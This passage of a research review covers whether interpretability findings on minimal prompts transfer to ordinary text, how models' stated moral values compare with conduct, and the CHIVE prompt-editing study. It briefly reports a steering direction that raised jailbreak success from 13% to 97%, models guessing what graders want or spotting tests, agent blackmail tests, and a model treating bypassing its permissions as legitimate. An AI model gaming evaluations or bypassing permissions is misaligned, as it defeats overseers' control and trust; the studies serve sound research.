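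On the colour questions, steering with the direction also worked when the prompts expressed doubt in other ways, by varying the source's credibility, the evidence cited or how many people agreed. A change of subject was a harder test. Shih and colleagues wrote matching prompts about what objects are made of and learned a second direction from them.

| Direction learned from | Gap closure, colour questions | Gap closure, material questions |
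|---|---|---|
| Colour prompts | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Material prompts | 0.21 | 0.57 |

(The colour figure differs from 0.68 because it comes from a separate run.) The colour direction barely worked on materials, although the model and prompt structure were the same. When the researchers kept the material direction but set it to values recorded on colour prompts, the gap closure was 0.68. This may not show transfer, because average values worked just as well as values from individual prompts. The colour prompts may have supplied little more than a "high" or "low" setting for a direction that already belonged to the material questions.

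In another experiment, swapping along four directions at once reproduced 84% of the natural difference on new colour questions, compared with 33% for one direction. (These figures average the two swaps, so the maximum is 100%.) But when the researchers shuffled the labels for confident claims and rumours as a control before constructing the four directions, the result was at least as good in 66 of 99 attempts. The extra directions therefore influence the answer, but there is no good evidence that they represent how reliable a claim is.

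Shih and colleagues also tried questions about countries and US states. A direction learned from one set separated confident claims from rumours in the other almost perfectly, but swapping values along it barely changed the answers. This failure is less informative than the one with materials because they swapped at only one layer at a time, and single-layer swaps were weaker on the colour questions too.

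Adding redundant sentences to these prompts changed neither the facts nor the question, but it shrank the difference between confident claims and rumours from 0.45 to 0.12 in one set and from 0.49 to 0.07 in the other. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. Ordinary prompts contain a lot of irrelevant text, so the behaviour may be much weaker there, whatever mechanism produces it.

### Induction on web text

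Some mechanisms have done better. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head attends to the B and makes it more likely to come next. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for such heads using 2,000 synthetic sequences, each with a random pair A B and a second A at the end. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the B at least 50 times as strongly as it would with its attention spread evenly.

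Four heads qualified in OLMoE, a model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. OLMoE predicted the B correctly on only 4.8% of the synthetic sequences. Removing the four heads lowered this to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.3%. The four heads had only 1.4 times the effect of the random ones.

Xu then removed the same heads while the model processed web text, at points where the next token had already appeared earlier. This reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing matched random heads, and changed the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. Heads found on meaningless sequences therefore also mattered on real text, where they differed more clearly from the matched heads. Xu also found that removing induction heads from Pythia-410M made its predictions on web text worse.

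The size of the effect is uncertain because Xu gives only ratios for OLMoE. A ratio of 7.5 could mean a loss of 7.5 points against 1 for random heads, or 0.75 points against 0.1. The ratios also depend on a single draw of random heads, and another draw could easily have made them much higher or lower. When Xu tried eight other draws on the synthetic sequences, with larger sets of heads, the remaining accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 15.6%.

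The criterion for choosing test positions is also fairly loose. A word such as "the" has nearly always appeared earlier in a passage, and a model can predict it from grammar alone. Testing only repeated pairs of rare words would isolate induction better, but would make the text less typical.

### A grammar circuit on encyclopedia sentences

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement, mainly with a template that produces pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which need "is" and "are". In Pythia-1b, they reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons influence the verb.

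They measured the model's preference $G$, the logit difference between the two verbs, and calculated two scores:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

$G_b$ is the preference on the original sentence, and $G_s$ is the preference on its partner. $G_{\text{avg}}$ is the preference after replacing the circuit's activations with average values, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the preference after replacing them with values from the partner. On the main template, $G_b$ was 3.48 and $G_s$ was −3.48. Averaging reduced the preference to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%, and swapping reversed it to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 83%.

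| Sentences | Pairs | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main template | 192 | 78% | 83% |
| With a subject relative clause | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| With an object relative clause | 192 | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia articles | 80 | 73% | 82% |

The scores for the Wikipedia sentences are close to those for the template the researchers used to find the circuit. This is stronger evidence than successful steering because the swaps used natural values. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, circuits for two groups of agreement templates shared almost no edges.

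The Wikipedia test isn't entirely natural, because the researchers wrote the partner for each sentence themselves. The circuit also failed when they added an adverb to the end of a template. English often puts an adverb just before the verb, and 80 sentences are too few to show how much this failure matters. The circuit is only part of the model's mechanism for agreement. Yao and colleagues built it partly by hand to describe one route, and another head carries some of the same information.

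### Knowing what the user wants

Grammar leaves little doubt about the right verb. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied the less definite question of whether a person who shares a finished project wants appreciation or criticism. Each message has two versions with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before this ending shows which response the person wants.

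Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback on about a third of the messages from people who wanted appreciation. Kwon found a direction that separates wanting feedback from wanting appreciation. Steering the model along it raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. On a subset of the messages, steering along this direction scored 14, while the best of 48 random directions of the same size scored 13.

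Kwon then wrote 23 messages without the template, including one about running a first 5K without stopping. The direction learned from templates identified the wish behind every message, and steering raised the share of suitable replies from 62% to 100%. That improvement must have been measured on fewer than 23 messages, because some of them asked for criticism and no whole number out of 23 gives 62%. Kwon describes the result as a smoke test and does not claim ecological validity.

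Steering towards appreciation also had a side effect on the template messages: it suppressed criticism that people had explicitly requested. The share of replies containing that criticism fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. The method also failed for a different wish, to have a difficulty heard rather than solved. A direction for that wish existed, but steering along it changed the replies no more than steering along random directions did. Success with one kind of intent is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for another.

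### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Testing a mechanism on new subject matter can also show that it is more general than its name suggests. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think. In a classic test of it, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The truck then moves to Juniper Lane. To say where Alice will look for the truck, a model has to use her outdated belief rather than the truck's current location.

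Someone who studied only such stories might call the attention heads responsible "belief heads". *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) adds two tasks without beliefs. In one, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. The other uses Python lists. If `b` was created with `b = a.copy()`, it keeps its old contents when `a` later changes, but if it was created with `b = a`, it changes too. In all three tasks, a belief, photograph or list may or may not be out of date.

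In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, attention heads in the middle layers responded to whether the belief, photograph or variable was out of date. A mostly separate group of later heads retrieved the answer. The researchers scored each head by how much its output from one prompt shifted the model's answer when inserted into the run on another prompt. Across all 1,920 heads, the scores for each pair of the three tasks correlated at between 0.76 and 0.90.

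They also steered 22 of the middle-layer heads, using directions learned from each task. Each edit was about as large as the head's natural change in the task being tested. The table shows each direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the direction learned from the tested task itself.

| Prompts tested | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
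| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On the belief stories, the photograph direction worked slightly better than the belief direction. Shuffling the directions among the heads almost eliminated the effect. A label such as "out-of-date detector" therefore fits these heads better than "belief head". But the transfer was far from complete in the other rows, so part of what the heads encode may depend on the task.

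The Python prompts also helped to rule out the possibility that the heads were tracking position in the text. In the stories, the outdated location always comes first, but in Python the researchers could vary position separately. The heads' outputs matched whether information was outdated much more closely than where it appeared.

Sahin and colleagues found no circuits specific to beliefs, but they don't conclude that the model has none. Their stories follow three simple templates with a single change of location, hair colour or shelf. Models often fail on more varied stories of this kind, and the researchers haven't tested whether the same heads matter for those stories.

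### Prompts that don't look like language

A minimal prompt can differ from ordinary text in form as well as content. The extreme case is a prompt written by a search program, which can look like gibberish and still make a model give the desired answer. *Unnatural Language Processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared such prompts with human-written ones and found that they produced different patterns of attention and activated different units, even when the outputs were similar. The paper tentatively suggests that only natural language engages the model's properly linguistic circuits.

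Later work by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues suggests that the difference is less absolute. In both machine-generated prompts and the Wikipedia passages they shortened, the last token had a strong influence and many of the others could be removed with little effect. The models may therefore process both kinds of prompt in partly similar ways, with the machine-generated ones relying more on a few key words.

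This concern hardly applies to "Give me a number between 1 and 30", which is an ordinary English sentence. It applies more to random-token padding, arbitrary symbols and the disguised BlocksWorld puzzles. But a mechanism found with odd-looking prompts can still operate on ordinary text, as induction heads do. A researcher who uses such prompts can also write a plain-language version and run the same intervention on both.

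### Why some mechanisms transfer

None of these studies tried to explain why some mechanisms transfer and others don't, so any answer is an inference from a few cases. A mechanism may transfer when it depends more on the form of the text than on its subject. Repeated words and singular or plural subjects occur in texts on every topic, and a model that handled them separately for each topic would waste much of its capacity. Recalling who made a product, however, depends on knowing about that product. Judging whether to believe a claim may also depend on the subject, which would explain why the colour direction failed on materials. If so, findings about moral choices based on bare questions should also be hard to generalise.

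The intent study fits this idea poorly, since wanting appreciation isn't a matter of form, but its test on ordinary messages was the weakest. The theory-of-mind study only partly fits, because the belief direction had only about a third of the Python direction's effect on code, even though being out of date is an abstract relation that doesn't depend on subject matter.

A mechanism may also work the same way on new text even though the researcher's description of it no longer fits. The heads in GPT-2 small suppressed copying in both true and false statements, and across several sentence structures. They looked unreliable only to someone who expected them to produce facts. Before concluding that a mechanism is limited to one topic, a researcher should check whether a broader or narrower description predicts both the successes and the failures.

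The tests also differ too much for a firm conclusion. Xu removed heads, Kwon steered with a direction, and Shih and colleagues swapped natural values. The three successes were on ordinary or hand-written text, while the failure on materials was on templates and involved different models. A fairer comparison would use one model and one set of encyclopedia passages. The researcher would swap natural values to test one process that depends on form, such as agreement, and one that depends on the subject, such as trust in a claim, with the same number of random controls for each. If agreement still transferred better, the difference would be hard to attribute to the method.

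## Moral values: direct questions compared with conduct in situations

Suppose a model advises a nurse to report a colleague's mistake. The advice may reflect a preference for honesty over loyalty, or hospital rules that require such reports. A researcher can exclude the second explanation by asking "Which matters more, honesty or loyalty?" The scores are also easy to compare across models and with people's scores, because everyone answers the same question. But developers and users care about a model's moral values mainly because they expect those values to affect its advice and actions, so the answer is of little use to them unless it predicts what the model does in a situation.

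### Questionnaires and bare choices

Many of these studies use ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed as common across cultures. Some of these values, such as hedonism, are moral only in a broad sense. The descriptions below are shortened from those in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026).

| Moral value | Typical concern |
|---|---|
| Universalism | Fairness and harm to people in general |
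| Benevolence | Care for people one is close to |
| Conformity | Respecting rules and avoiding conflict |
| Tradition | Customs and family expectations |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Power | Control, status and influence |
| Achievement | Success and competence |
| Hedonism | Comfort and enjoyment |
| Stimulation | Novelty and intensity |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

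Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, roughly in this order, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence is next to universalism and far from achievement.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) measures all ten values with 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to have new ideas and do things in an original way. Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Researchers average the ratings for each moral value, then subtract the respondent's average over all 40 items. Someone who averages 5 on the benevolence items and 4 on the whole questionnaire gets a benevolence score of +1. Without the subtraction, a habit of giving high ratings would look like strong moral values. Since a model's answers can vary from run to run, *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) repeats each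 prompt 100 times.

In a bare choice, a model picks one of two options. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses such choices to rank people, companies and countries, for example by asking which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. Each pair appears in both orders. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength and treats the strengths of two options as logits to calculate the probability of choosing each. If a language model chooses A over B 90% of the time, their strengths differ by ln 9, or about 2.2.

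Models' answers to direct questions follow a fairly stable pattern. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models questions based on an international survey, querying each model 150,000 times. Each model's answers varied around its own centre, and the more advanced models had similar centres. Most models were further from the closest national population than any two national populations were from each other. However, a stable pattern of answers could have little effect on what a model does.

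### Stated moral values and choices in situations

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang and colleagues compared PVQ-40 answers with decisions about 3,000 situations taken from Reddit requests for advice on work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions to match each of the ten moral values, which the researchers arranged into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one situation, a parent complains that their ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to meet a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The parent could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or appeal to family traditions.

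Ten models and 47 people took both tests, each of which gives a profile of ten scores. Five of the models were from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The models' situation profiles were almost identical, with every pair correlating at 0.99 to 1.00. Their questionnaire profiles were also alike, with correlations above 0.85 for every pair without Gemini, whose correlations with the other models averaged 0.70. But the correlation between the questionnaire and the situations was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

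The models could identify which actions expressed the moral values. When told to pick the action that best expressed a named value, four of them were right 88.7% of the time on average. Their accuracy fell slightly when they were told to act as someone who held that value. Gemini had the largest drop, averaging 3.9%.

The near-perfect agreement in the situations may reflect the options more than the models' moral values. Proposing a meeting is sensible advice for the parent, whichever moral value it expresses, and insisting on being consulted could easily start a fight. If actions written to express power tend to be bad advice, any competent adviser will avoid them. The average person's profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model's, as this explanation would predict.

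Individual people differed far more than models, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but part of that spread is noise. Each person answered about 107 questions, while most models answered all 15,000, so the estimate of how often a person chooses a moral value when it is offered can be off by up to 15 percentage points. Each profile also has only ten scores, so the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. That is too wide to show that the gap between questionnaire and situations is larger for models than for people.

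Huang and colleagues also tested five wordings of the instructions for each task. Across wordings, the standard deviation of the scores was 9.3% of the mean for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the situations. This counts against the assumption that a barer question gives a cleaner measurement. But the comparison is a little unfair to the questionnaire, because it has only 40 items over which to average out chance, rather than thousands, and the rewording changed its scale. A rating of 3 meant "a little like me" in one version and "somewhat aligned with my approach" in another. Rewording may also have moved the ratings up or down without changing their order much. With a Chinese translation, every model's profile correlated at 0.95 or higher with its English one.

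### Advice in conversation

Users rarely ask a model to choose among four prepared actions. Rakshit and colleagues had models write advice for 4,941 dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model first stated whether its advice should encourage each of the ten moral values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of reasoning. A judge model labelled the moral values in each reply. The score, macro-F1, is 1 if all the labels match the stated inclinations, and it weights the three labels equally, however rare they are. The table covers 500 of the dilemmas.

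| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

In three of the four models, replies matched the model's stated inclinations less well when it reasoned first. GPT-4o often brought up stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its reply, while security and universalism were more likely to appear in both. Rewriting GPT-4o's finished reply to fit its stated inclinations raised the score from 0.451 to as much as 0.577, while revising only the reasoning raised it from 0.432 to 0.444 at best. The gap therefore seems to arise largely when the model writes the reply.

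A model can score low without contradicting itself, because the scoring counts any moral value the reply doesn't mention as neutral. For example, a model that would encourage six values but writes a short reply supporting three loses marks for the other three, even if the reply doesn't oppose them. The judge model also agreed only moderately well with human labels (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

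Lack of context can't explain this gap, because the models were given the dilemma when they stated their inclinations. Rating moral values and writing advice are different tasks, and they can produce different results even for the same situation. This difference between tasks may also explain some of the gap in *Knowing But Not Doing*.

### Do preferences affect how a model works?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences models express in simple choices also act as motives. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, where a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won.

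| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The judges were also language models, and they couldn't see what the sponsor had promised. The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could do better work and the judges could detect it. This is good evidence that a coherent ranking need not affect the quality of a model's work, but weaker evidence that the ranking reflects no real preference, because both options saved lives in three of the four sets of outcomes. Someone who would rather save people in one country than another might work equally hard for either.

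Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but results for task performance were mixed or null. Recommending a charity is a choice between options, so it resembles the preference questions much more than writing an essay does. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, rankings based on chat questions that set two values against each other predicted some behaviour in new settings, but not consistently.

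Even choices about money can differ from stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to a model's answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict the last round of several games. No decisions follow the last round, so planning ahead can't explain a failed prediction. Predicted and observed results differed most consistently in the model's own payoff.

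### Moral values with and without an instruction

A model may express a moral value because of its training or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared these two causes inside several open models. They collected replies to the same 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations under two conditions. In one, the system prompt, which holds a developer's background instructions, was empty. In the other, it told the model to prioritise a particular moral value, in one of 500 wordings.

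GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the moral value in question. For each condition, the researchers took the difference between the two groups' average residual streams. This gave an intrinsic vector for the empty system prompt and a prompted vector for the instruction.

The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a moral value partly overlapped. If the intrinsic vector were (4, 1) and the prompted vector were (4, −1), the first number would be the shared part and the second would be the difference. In the models, the shared parts for the ten moral values roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, while the differences did not. This suggests that the shared part represents much of each moral value's meaning.

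The researchers steered models with each vector, then repeated this after removing the vector's overlap with the other one. The questionnaire figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over five languages. The last column measures the variety of the replies as the share of their two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Vector | Rise in PVQ rating | Variety of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | 0.362 |
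| Prompted | +2.21 | 0.342 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | 0.402 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | 0.203 |

The prompted vector steered the model better, but the intrinsic vector gave more varied replies. Once the overlap between the two was removed, the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept most of its own but made the replies repetitive. When used to steer towards achievement, the intrinsic vector produced words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted vector produced words such as "achievement" and "goals".

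Part of the instruction's effect has little to do with any particular moral value. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. Steering along the average of these differences also made models more likely to obey harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 13% to 97%. If a model is told to answer a questionnaire as a benevolent person, its answers may therefore reflect obedience as well as benevolence.

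These vectors, derived from ordinary messages, changed both answers to the bare questionnaire and conduct in text-based adventure games, where steering towards power increased power-seeking and steering towards benevolence reduced it. But the edit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was four times the average difference between replies with and without the moral value, and the researchers applied it at every token. Like the oversized edits to known and unknown names, this is evidence that the vectors can control behaviour. Swapping naturally occurring activation values between a questionnaire and a conversation would better test whether the model normally relies on the same direction in both.

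### The case against short dilemmas

The essay *Stated values, revealed habits*, from the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, argues that short dilemmas without context can't predict what a model will do when it works autonomously. Its main example is a tourist in Thailand who asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. Models condemned the trek, but the same models chose the trek when they acted as travel agents and had to book an outing.

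The essay's explanation starts with training, which rewards models for answers that a grader likes. A short dilemma makes it easy to work out what the grader wants. DeepSeek v3's reasoning about the elephant question began by noting that the user probably wanted help with an ethical choice. A model can also favour sanctuaries without suspecting a test, because people who compare them with treks online are nearly always arguing for sanctuaries, and the model can continue that argument. A booking task lacks this cue, so the model may book the trip as it usually would.

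The second part of the explanation is convincing because it assumes no deception, only the same kind of learned association that makes "oak" the usual answer to a request to name a tree. The evidence that models are guessing what graders want is weaker. Scores on the animal-welfare test rose with scores on logic puzzles that also require inferring a designer's intention, but only six models had both scores, and the essay calls this weak evidence.

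The elephant example also changes several things at once. The travel agent has tools, search results, three options and a customer to satisfy, and the request no longer contrasts a trek with a sanctuary. A model might weigh the elephants' welfare equally in both cases but give the customer's wishes more weight when booking. The essay gives no booking rates, so the size of the reversal is unclear.

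### What situations add

Defenders of bare questions can reply that situations introduce their own confounds. In the travel-agent test, for example, the designers first wrote the search results by hand, and these were unrealistic enough that models identified the scenario as a possible test. The designers replaced them with saved results from real searches, but at least one model detected that these were out of date.

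The answer format can also create or hide a gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 moral values for 24 models, once from bare comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They then varied whether a model could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" instead of taking a side.

| Bare comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
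| Must take a side | Must take a side | About 0.2 in Llama-3.1-405B |
| May stay neutral | Must take a side | About 0.7 in Llama-3.1-405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative in many models |

Llama's apparent inconsistency mostly disappeared when the bare comparisons allowed neutral answers. Forcing a choice had presumably added weak or arbitrary preferences to the ranking. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models chose them so often that too few clear choices remained for a reliable ranking. Both the 0.2 and the near-zero figures could therefore be mistaken for evidence that a model doesn't act on its moral values. The table also shows that bare questions can produce artefacts too, since the bare comparisons needed fixing.

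Artificial situations may not predict conduct much better than questions do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to predict how 12 models would behave in nine evaluations of problems such as lying under pressure and breaking company policy in *Strangers to Themselves*. For example, they predicted how often a model would abandon a right answer in each of many school and university subjects when a user objected. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

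| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's description of its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| The same, framed as a conflict between its stated values | 0.09 |
| The model's behaviour in newly generated situations | 0.14 |
| The model's own prediction after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Other models' average behaviour predicted the model's behaviour far better than its answers about itself or its conduct in invented situations did. The self-descriptions also contained little that was specific to the model. Even when it was shown the exact test items, its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were as accurate as its predictions about itself (0.28 against 0.24).

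One result supports the essay. On a test of serious misconduct by autonomous agents, such as blackmail, the generated situations scored 0.56 and self-description scored 0.19. But on two tests of whether agents follow company policy, the generated situations scored −0.05 and 0.25. The generated situations may help with autonomous work only when they closely resemble that work.

### A comparison that could decide

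The two sides disagree about what predicts a model's conduct, so comparing them requires conduct that neither method has already measured. Researchers could give a dozen or more models several hundred agent tasks, such as booking trips or ordering supplies, in which a moral value is at stake but the prompt never mentions it. They would then predict each model's conduct from its answers to PVQ-40, bare choices that allow neutral answers, short dilemmas and realistic situations, using the same number of answers for each method. The models must differ in their conduct, because otherwise the same prediction would fit all of them.

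Blandfort and Pawar's study provides two of the necessary controls. One is the average conduct of the other models, since a questionnaire that predicts a model's conduct no better than this average reveals little about that model. The other is a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the random error in the measured conduct. If the ceiling is 0.6, a correlation of 0.45 is a good result. Zhou and Ackerman's effort instruction suggests a third control: telling the models to consider animal welfare. If the bookings still don't change, the task can't detect the moral value.

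Researchers would have little reason to use realistic situations if bare questions predicted conduct equally well. If the situations predicted it clearly better, the essay's criticism would hold, at least for autonomous work. Researchers could then look for the cause by turning the elephant question into the booking task one change at a time. They might first remove the mention of a sanctuary, then ask for a booking instead of an opinion, then add the search results. If removing the sanctuary changed the answer, the cause would be the wording of the dilemma, and a better bare question might be enough.

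## Starting from ordinary prompts instead, and the case for each approach

Turning the elephant question into a booking task means adding detail to a minimal prompt until the answer changes. A researcher can also start with the booking task, where the model chooses the trek, and change one part of the prompt at a time. If the model still chooses the trek after the customer's budget is removed, the budget probably isn't the cause. If it switches to the sanctuary when the search results are reordered, their order probably matters. The researcher keeps only the changes that alter the answer.

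With this procedure, the researcher knows from the start that the behaviour occurs on an ordinary prompt. But testing the parts of a long prompt one at a time can miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose a shopkeeper's prompt mentions that a competitor gives 20% off and that last year's discount was also 20%. Removing either sentence might leave the answer at 20%, so each would seem irrelevant, even if removing both would change the answer.

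### How CHIVE works

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this procedure in a research programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 replies to each.
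2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single reply, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new replies, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for every reply.
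4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards the poorly supported ones.

In one case, a user asked for an explanation of a 50-line animation script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction below 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 replies misstated the range. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 replies made the mistake.

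The mistake returned with the names `upper` and `lower`, so it didn't depend on the exact words "max" and "min". It was rare with `multiplier` and `offset`, so avoiding it didn't require short names. The agent concluded that Gemma relied on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on such explanations, which can be convincing and still leave out an important cause. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moves the rate by at most 15. They exclude edits that fall in between because the measurements are noisy. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two sets of 30 replies to the same prompt can differ by 25 points. For the same reason, an edit that seems to do nothing may have a modest effect.

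### Predicting the effect of an edit

If a tool for reading a model's internals reveals why the model did something, it should help predict which edits would change that behaviour. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues gave a second model, the predictor, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also send up to five requests to one of three tools that read the studied model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features.

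The score in the table is the probability that the predictor gives a higher rating to an edit that changes the behaviour than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The results cover 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma-3-27B.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
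| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools helped with some individual predictions but misled the predictors on others. In one misleading case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

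The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Looser hints were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could infer from the conversation. Such tools have worked better on models trained to hide a secret, because the secret is in the activations but not in the prompt. Here the cause was usually in the prompt, which the predictor already had.

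### What this means for minimal prompts

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could change them could approximate the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against activation patching or steering, which change activations. Most work on minimal prompts relies on such interventions, so the study didn't test that work's central method.

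CHIVE also excludes the behaviour that the number request isolates. It leaves out prompts under 400 characters because they tend to produce simple, generic behaviour. Its filters also remove behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a small edit. Choosing between those names is value selection, as is choosing between 17 and 15. The conclusion about the tools held without the filters, but the prompts were still long.

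The result does strengthen the case for caution about causal claims, whatever the prompt. Anthropic uses similar tools to assess new models, and has reported, for example, that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that view, which is a claim about cause. They recommend treating such claims as merely suggestive when they rest on the tools' output. They also note that most of the behaviour they tested was simpler than the misconduct Anthropic's reports investigate, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour.

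CHIVE also shows that a researcher can isolate a cause without shortening the prompt. The versions with `max` and `a` form a contrast pair inside a 50-line script. But comparing them identifies a cause in the prompt, not a mechanism in the model. To find the mechanism, a researcher could cut the prompt down to the function and ask what range it returns. If the names still changed the answer, the short prompt would be much easier to study with activation patching. If Gemma gave the right range with either set of names, the rest of the original script or the more general original request must have contributed to the mistake.

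Similarly, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. It gave the same explanation when given the fragment alone, so the mistake didn't depend on the surrounding code. Cutting down an ordinary prompt has an advantage over inventing a minimal one, because the researcher already knows that the behaviour occurs on an ordinary prompt.

### When deleting a part changes the task

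Deleting part of a prompt seems a natural way to measure how much that part matters. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) use a program to divide a prompt into three parts and remove each in turn, then measure how often the model's answer changes.

In one prompt, Kalinda and her mother are doing a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many, so together they need 60 minutes. The prompt asks for the time in hours, but tells the model to give a smaller number than the calculation gives. Claude Opus 4.7 did not follow that instruction and answered "1" in all five replies.

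| Part removed | Five answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
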